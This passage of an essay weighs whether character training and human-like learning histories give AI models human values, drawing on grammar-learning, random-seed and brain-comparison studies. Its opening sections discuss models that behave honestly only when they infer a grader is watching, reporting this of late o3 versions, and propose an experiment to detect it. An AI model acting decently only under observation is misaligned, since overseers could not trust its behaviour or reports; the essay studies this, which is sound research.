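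The weak point is the assumption that all training counts equally. If the tests reward something that the character training forbids, the model can do well at both by behaving decently only when its decency is being graded. Pope answered on AXRP that deep learning favors rules that change little from one situation to another. He said "always be honest" is such a rule, whereas "be honest unless they won't notice" requires the model to keep checking whether anyone will notice. Filan objected that "do whatever gets a good rating" is an equally uniform rule. The honesty of late versions of o3 depended on what they inferred the grader wanted, which suggests that Filan's worry was justified.

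Pope also mentioned a model that somebody had trained too hard to express positive sentiment. It steered every conversation toward a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. Pope argued that nobody would want such a model, so developers have a reason to keep their models flexible. This commercial pressure works against an obsession with weddings because the obsession is obvious and useless. It would do less to prevent a ruthless model, which might be very useful until it had a reason to act differently.

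Byrnes is less certain about language models than the title of his essay suggests. In *6 reasons*, he notes that they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, and asks whether this would last if they became far more powerful. He answers "Beats me", since he doesn't expect them to become that powerful. He told Shapira that continually updating the models' connections with new knowledge would probably make them less friendly. His confident prediction is about AI that learns by reinforcement without imitating people.

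### An experiment that would separate the two views

The o3 results don't settle the matter, because that run included no character training and the optimists mainly propose continuing such training. A better experiment would start with one model that already had a good character and make three copies. The first would get no further training, the second a long course of reinforcement on automatic tests, and the third the same course with character training mixed in throughout. At regular intervals, researchers would put all three in unfamiliar situations where they could gain from a harmful shortcut, and vary what the copies believed about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did.

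If Byrnes is right about language models, the second copy should become steadily more ruthless, and the third should eventually follow as more of its knowledge comes from its own successes and less from human writing. The optimists would expect the third copy to stop growing more ruthless and to remain decent even when it believed that no grader cared. If it behaved perfectly only when it thought a grader wanted it to, that would support Byrnes.

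## Whether similar training makes different architectures generalize alike

Suppose engineers give a network something like a human childhood, with suitable rewards and company, and it then behaves like a well-raised child in every situation the childhood covered. According to premise 5, it will also behave like the child in situations the childhood did not cover, whatever its architecture. Simple arithmetic shows that this premise can be false, and experiments on grammar and vision give some idea of when it is.

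### Two learners and one rescue

In the earlier calculation, a woman responded to two features, a child's need and a visible face. One rescue raised her probability of helping from 0.50 to 0.73 for a child in front of her, and to 0.62 for an unseen child.

A second learner has only one feature, which equals √2 when a needy child's face is visible and 0 otherwise. Its weight starts at 0, so it also helps half the time at first. After the same rescue and reward, the same rule changes its weight to 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) × √2, or about 0.71. The next time it sees a needy child's face, its sum is 0.71 × √2 = 1, and it helps with probability 0.73, as the woman does. But when a needy child's face isn't visible, the feature is 0, so the sum is 0 and the probability stays at 0.50.

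The reason is easy to see in general. A reward for acting in situation x changes the weights by αR(1 − p)x, so it changes the sum for some other situation x′ by

αR(1 − p)(x·x′)

The factor x·x′ measures how far the two situations overlap as the learner represents them.

| New situation | First learner: overlap with the rescue | Probability of helping | Second learner: overlap with the rescue | Probability of helping |
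|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's face visible | 2 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Child out of sight | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two learners would remain equally likely to help a child in front of them however many they rescued this way, so someone who only watched them at ponds could not tell them apart. After a second rescue, both would help such a child with probability 0.82, but their probabilities of helping an unseen child would be 0.68 and 0.50.

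The second learner is an extreme case, because no reward could teach it to help an unseen child. If it had a separate feature for unseen children in need, it could learn to help them, but only from rewards for doing so, not from its rescues at the pond.

This proves that learners with identical histories can generalize differently, but not that they usually do. Both learners had fixed features, whereas brains and networks learn most of theirs from experience. If they learn those features mostly through prediction, as Pope believes, two architectures that encounter the same world might end up with much the same features, and their overlaps would match too.

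### Learning to ask a question

Grammar offers a clean test of whether architectures generalize alike, because two rules can fit every training sentence and still give different results on a new one. To turn "the boy can read" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner who hears this might infer a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which depends on how words group into phrases and moves the main clause's auxiliary. Given "the boy who has talked can read", the linear rule produces "has the boy who talked can read?" and the hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "can the boy who has talked read?"

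Children between three and five mostly follow the hierarchical rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, and so must have an innate bias toward hierarchical rules. Other researchers dispute how rare such sentences are.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained 100 copies each of several network designs, from different random starting points, on the same sentences, which all fitted both rules. Most of the designs were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary. On the new sentences, the median GRU, a popular kind of recurrent network, began its question with the correct auxiliary 78 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the median LSTM, another popular kind. The two perform so similarly in practice that engineers often treat them as interchangeable.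 When the researchers changed the mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier words, the GRU's figure fell to 17 percent.

Part of the gap came from whether the networks limit the size of their numbers, which has no obvious connection to grammar. A GRU keeps the numbers in its summary between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's numbers can grow without limit. This may help the LSTM count words and so favor a rule based on position. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its figure from 5 to 43 percent, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its figure from 78 to 54 percent.

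None of these networks had a general preference for hierarchy. In a second task they had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, and they nearly always matched the verb to the nearest noun, producing "swim" instead of "swims". Only networks built around a tree of the sentence's phrases were hierarchical on both tasks, and only if the researchers supplied the correct tree. More recent designs seem to need less information about sentence structure. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks with a stack, a form of memory that returns the latest item first, which suits nested phrases. Some of them learned the hierarchical rule from the words alone.

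Architecture had this influence only because the training sentences fitted both rules. When McCoy and colleagues trained the networks on questions that fitted only one rule, tree-based and recurrent networks always chose the auxiliary that rule required, whichever rule it was.

### The same networks with a different objective

In those experiments, the error depended only on the words of the output, such as the finished question. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared this objective with four others in transformers. Only language modeling, in which the network predicts every word of both the statement and the question, consistently led to hierarchical rules across five grammar tasks. On English questions, transformers trained this way chose the correct auxiliary about 75 percent of the time on average. Transformers trained with the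 other objectives never quite matched that, even when the researchers varied their size and number of layers.

A GRU, which is a type of recurrent network, also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained by language modeling, but not when trained on the older objective. The apparent limitation of the architecture was therefore partly an effect of the training objective.

Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. The linear rule is simpler for a network that only has to pick the first word of a question, but a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler way to account for whole sentences. This matters for Pope's argument that deep learning favors uniform rules such as "always be honest", because which rule is simplest depends on what else the network has to predict or do.

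They also found that one network can contain both rules at once. Partway through training, one transformer followed the hierarchical rule on only 30 percent of the new sentences. By switching off some of its components, the researchers isolated one part that always followed this rule and another that always followed the linear rule. Both parts remained detectable through most of training, even as the whole network came to follow the hierarchical rule more often. But when the researchers added 10,000 sentences that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule. The two parts look a little like competing shards, though they implement rules of grammar rather than goals.

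### Networks that hear what children hear

Experiments with artificial sentences compare networks with one another. To compare them with people, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on about 8.5 million words of real speech to children (*How poor is the stimulus?*, 2023). An American child hears roughly 10 to 33 million words by age three. The researchers then gave each network six versions of a question and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. This was a fully hierarchical version 26 percent of the time for the LSTMs and 27 percent for the transformers.

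These two architectures process sentences very differently yet generalized almost identically, which supports the weak version of the claim about training. However, neither generalized like a child who had heard similar speech, which counts against the strong version. A defender of premise 5 can answer that the histories weren't similar, because a child also hears tone of voice, sees what people are talking about and takes part in the conversation. The experiment can't show whether the difference comes from this additional experience or from an innate bias in the child.

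In a second experiment, some networks practiced predicting the next word before they learned to turn statements into questions. This extra practice made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers slightly less so.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, varied both architecture and data. Their transformers first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, either from 5 million words of speech to children or from 10 million words of Wikipedia. All were then trained on the same artificial sentences. The table shows how often networks that differed only in their number of layers began new questions with the correct auxiliary.

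| Layers in each half of the network | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

The number of layers and the training text both mattered. A two-layer network trained on speech to children did about as well as a 16-layer network trained on Wikipedia. An eight-layer network needed about a billion words of Wikipedia to produce the correct auxiliary in more than half of the new questions. Mixing speech to children into 100 million words of Wikipedia did not help. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the simple language might have to come first, as it does for a child.

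Two studies trained networks on speech addressed to children and reached opposite conclusions about whether it teaches the hierarchical rule. The studies differed in architecture, in training objective, and in whether the later practice used real questions or a much larger set of artificial ones. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Premise 5 refers to "similar histories", but these results show how hard it is to say in advance which similarities will matter.

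It is not always clear whether a bias comes from architecture or training. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests several ways of giving a network human-inspired biases. One imitates a young child's limited memory, and another pretrains the network on an artificial language of matching brackets. This pretraining adds a preference for hierarchy without changing the network's design.

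### When only the random seed differs

Software sets a network's connections to random values before training and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines the starting values and the order of the examples, and engineers usually pay it little attention.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of a small final part and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on familiar kinds of sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where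 the first does not imply the second.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies. One made some use of grammar, and the other mostly checked whether the two sentences contained the same words. In a later grammar experiment, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks trained with some random seeds settled on one rule, while those trained with other seeds kept switching between rules throughout training. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady in both cases.

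These copies were trained on examples in different orders, so their learning histories were not identical. But those histories were far more alike than those of any two children. If copies this similar can disagree so sharply, premise 5 can't be exactly true even for learners with the same architecture.

The claim could still be true in a looser form. Identical twins who grow up together also differ in their values, and nobody concludes that one lacks human values. A defender could therefore argue that a network with a human history would differ from people no more than people differ from one another. To test this, researchers would have to train each architecture several times, because single networks could differ by chance. The same caution applies to the o3 results.

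Because networks trained from different seeds can generalize differently, engineers can train ten and keep the one that generalizes best, as long as they have a test that shows the difference.

### Whether different networks see the same features

Vision researchers compare learned features more directly. They check how well a weighted sum of a network's activity predicts brain recordings, as in the studies of the brain's language regions, but with photographs instead of text. By this measure, architecture seems to matter little. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, found that networks without convolution predicted brain activity about as well as networks with it, but the task a network had learned made a clear difference. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, describe a 2024 study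 by Conwell's group in which very different architectures again achieved similar scores, and the variety of training images had the most consistent influence.

Studies like these usually rely on networks built by others, which tend to differ in several ways at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained their own networks, all based on one transformer design. Training tripled the largest network's average score for similarity to the brain. Among four smaller networks, the biggest had about 50 times as many connections as the smallest but scored only about 11 percent higher. The kind of image also mattered, and large networks trained on the most photographs of the human world, as opposed to satellite or microscope images, scored highest. The networks quickly came to resemble the brain's early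 visual areas but needed far more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and is presumably more relevant to values.

Such different networks may match the brain about equally well because they share a few brain-like ways of responding to pictures. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared 19 networks with different architectures trained on the same task, nine with the same architecture trained on different tasks, and 20 that differed only in their random seed. They divided each network's activity into dimensions, which are independent ways in which it varies from picture to picture. Most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A few appeared in almost every network, and these were also the most brain-like. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions hardly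 changed its resemblance to the brain.

This is encouraging for premise 5, because different learners developed a common core of features after learning from similar pictures. But the usual scores mostly reflect this core and capture little of the many dimensions in which the networks differ. If a decision in an unfamiliar situation depended on one of those dimensions, two networks with the same score could make different decisions.

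A weighted sum can also hide the kind of difference that separated the two learners at the pond. In any scene with a needy child, the second learner's only feature equals the woman's "face visible" feature multiplied by √2, so a weighted sum of her features would predict it perfectly, although the two learners generalize differently. For each pair of pictures, a stricter method measures how similar a network's two responses are to each other. It does the same for a brain, then compares the two sets of similarities. These similarities are closely related to the overlap x·x′, so this method is better suited to premise 5.

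Höfling and colleagues applied both methods to 47 networks and to recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. With weighted sums, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Comparing lists of similarities gave no evidence that the networks had caught up. The researchers then measured how each visual area relates to all the others, a pattern that varies little from person to person. Even the top networks often failed to reproduce it, and networks with nearly equal scores differed greatly.

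Other recent work gives more reasons for caution:

- *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found cases in which trained and untrained networks predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different aspects of them.
- *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that, in the first visual area of the cortex, ordinary training improved predictions only modestly over random connections. Filters designed by hand did substantially better than learned networks. Training on images altered to fool the network also gave a closer match than ordinary training, so the objective matters as well.
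- *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between the accuracy of 594 vision networks and their resemblance to the brain, which means that accuracy accounts for about 28 percent of the variation. Transformers were slightly more brain-like than convolutional networks of the same accuracy.

A feature can also strongly affect behavior while making up little of a network's activity. *Representation Biases* shows that networks represent some features more strongly than others, depending on factors such as how complex or common they are, and that this can mislead comparisons with brains. Concern for others could be one of the weakly represented features, in which case we could learn little about it from a high overall similarity score.

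### Learning rules, noise and wiring

Brains and artificial networks also differ in their physical machinery for learning. Artificial networks normally use backpropagation to work out how to change their connections. It starts with the error in the output and works backward through the layers, using the strength of each connection to calculate how much earlier ones contributed to the error. Neuroscientists doubt that brains do exactly this, because a neuron has no obvious access to the strengths of connections further along. Many of their proposed alternatives use signals available near each connection, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and a burst of dopamine.

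A different rule could change generalization even if everything else stayed the same. After the first rescue, the rule in the example credited the woman's two features equally, so her weights were (0.5, 0.5). Another rule might credit only one feature, making the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). With any of these weights, she would help a child in front of her with probability 0.73. But she would help an unseen child with probability 0.73 if the credit went to the child's need, and 0.50 if it went to the face.

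The learning rule is part of the training process, so a difference in learning rules counts against premise 4 but doesn't affect premise 5. In practice, the learning rule is hard to separate from the architecture, because a brain's physical design limits which rules it can use. An engineer who wanted to use the brain's rule might have to copy some of that design.

Pope's concession about neural noise is harder for premise 5 to absorb. On AXRP, he based it on research showing that the noise in a training algorithm influences how a network generalizes. That noise affects how connections change, while the noise in neurons affects every signal they send, so the comparison is loose. Still, there is a simple reason to expect noisy signals to matter. If random fluctuations with variance σ² affect each of the woman's features independently, the variance of her sum is

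σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

The variance of the weighted sum is 0.5σ² with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and σ² with weights of (1, 0), although the average sum at the pond is 1 in both cases. If a learner does better when it acts consistently, noise would lead it to spread its weights, and it would then treat unseen children the way the original woman does.

The distance between brain regions could matter in a similar way. Long nerve fibers take up space and use energy, so the brain has many more short connections than long ones. Transformers don't have this constraint. Perhaps the brain's layout makes it easier to connect a feeling with a face than with a number, and this is partly why one visible victim moves people more than a statistic. That is only a guess, and people's learning histories could also explain the effect.

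Pope also pointed out that babies probably have a built-in tendency to look at faces. This tendency affects what they learn about, although it is neither a reward nor a prediction. A defender of premise 5 can accept it because it works by changing the child's experience, and engineers could imitate it by showing a network more faces. Noise and wiring, by contrast, can change what a learner takes from the same experience. The grammar experiments by McCoy and colleagues are a reason to take such details seriously. Limiting an LSTM's numbers, much as a neuron's firing rate is limited, was enough to raise its use of the hierarchical rule from 5 to 43 percent.

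### From grammar and vision to values

Results about grammar and vision may not apply directly to values, because a network can learn to form English questions or recognize a crying child without wanting anything. But the rescue calculation gives a reason to expect some of these results to apply. What a learner learns from a reward depends on which situations it treats as similar, and architecture, objective and data all affected that in these experiments.

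The scale of modern training favors premise 5. The grammar networks were small and had seen little text, while models trained on huge amounts of text do well with questions. The more cases training covers, the fewer depend on architecture. People have written at length about lying, theft and the care of children, so very different networks might well learn similar views on these matters. Architecture could matter more for questions people have written much less about, such as what someone should do after making a thousand copies of themselves.

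Training is also more ambiguous for values than for grammar. A child who has learned the wrong grammatical rule soon shows it in how she forms questions, but years of honest behavior under supervision fit both "be honest" and "be honest when somebody might check". When training fits more than one rule, architecture, or even the random seed, can determine which one is learned.

In another respect, human-like values require a less exact match than question formation does, because good people differ widely in how much they do for distant strangers, while the question about the boy has only one correct form. A network that helped unseen children with probability 0.50, where the woman helped with probability 0.62, would still be within the human range. A difference that no human upbringing produces would be more serious, such as a network caring about children only when a camera shows their faces.

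Comparisons of values across models rarely isolate architecture. Training in beneficial traits and tests for reward-seeking have both given different results in different models, but those models also differed in their earlier training. A fairer comparison would be to train a transformer and a recurrent network on the same text and rewards in the same order, with perhaps ten random seeds each, and then test them on choices where two trained values conflict. If their choices differed by 5 percentage points on average between architectures but by 30 between seeds of the same architecture, architecture would be a minor influence. Even then, the result might not extend to brains, because the LSTMs and transformers that learned from speech to children generalized like each other but not like the children.

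Engineers can keep architecture from determining which rule a network learns by training it on cases where the possible rules disagree. About 10,000 extra sentences were enough to get rid of the linear rule. For values, engineers could reward a network for helping children it can't see, or for being honest when checking seems impossible. But this works only against wrong rules they have already thought of.
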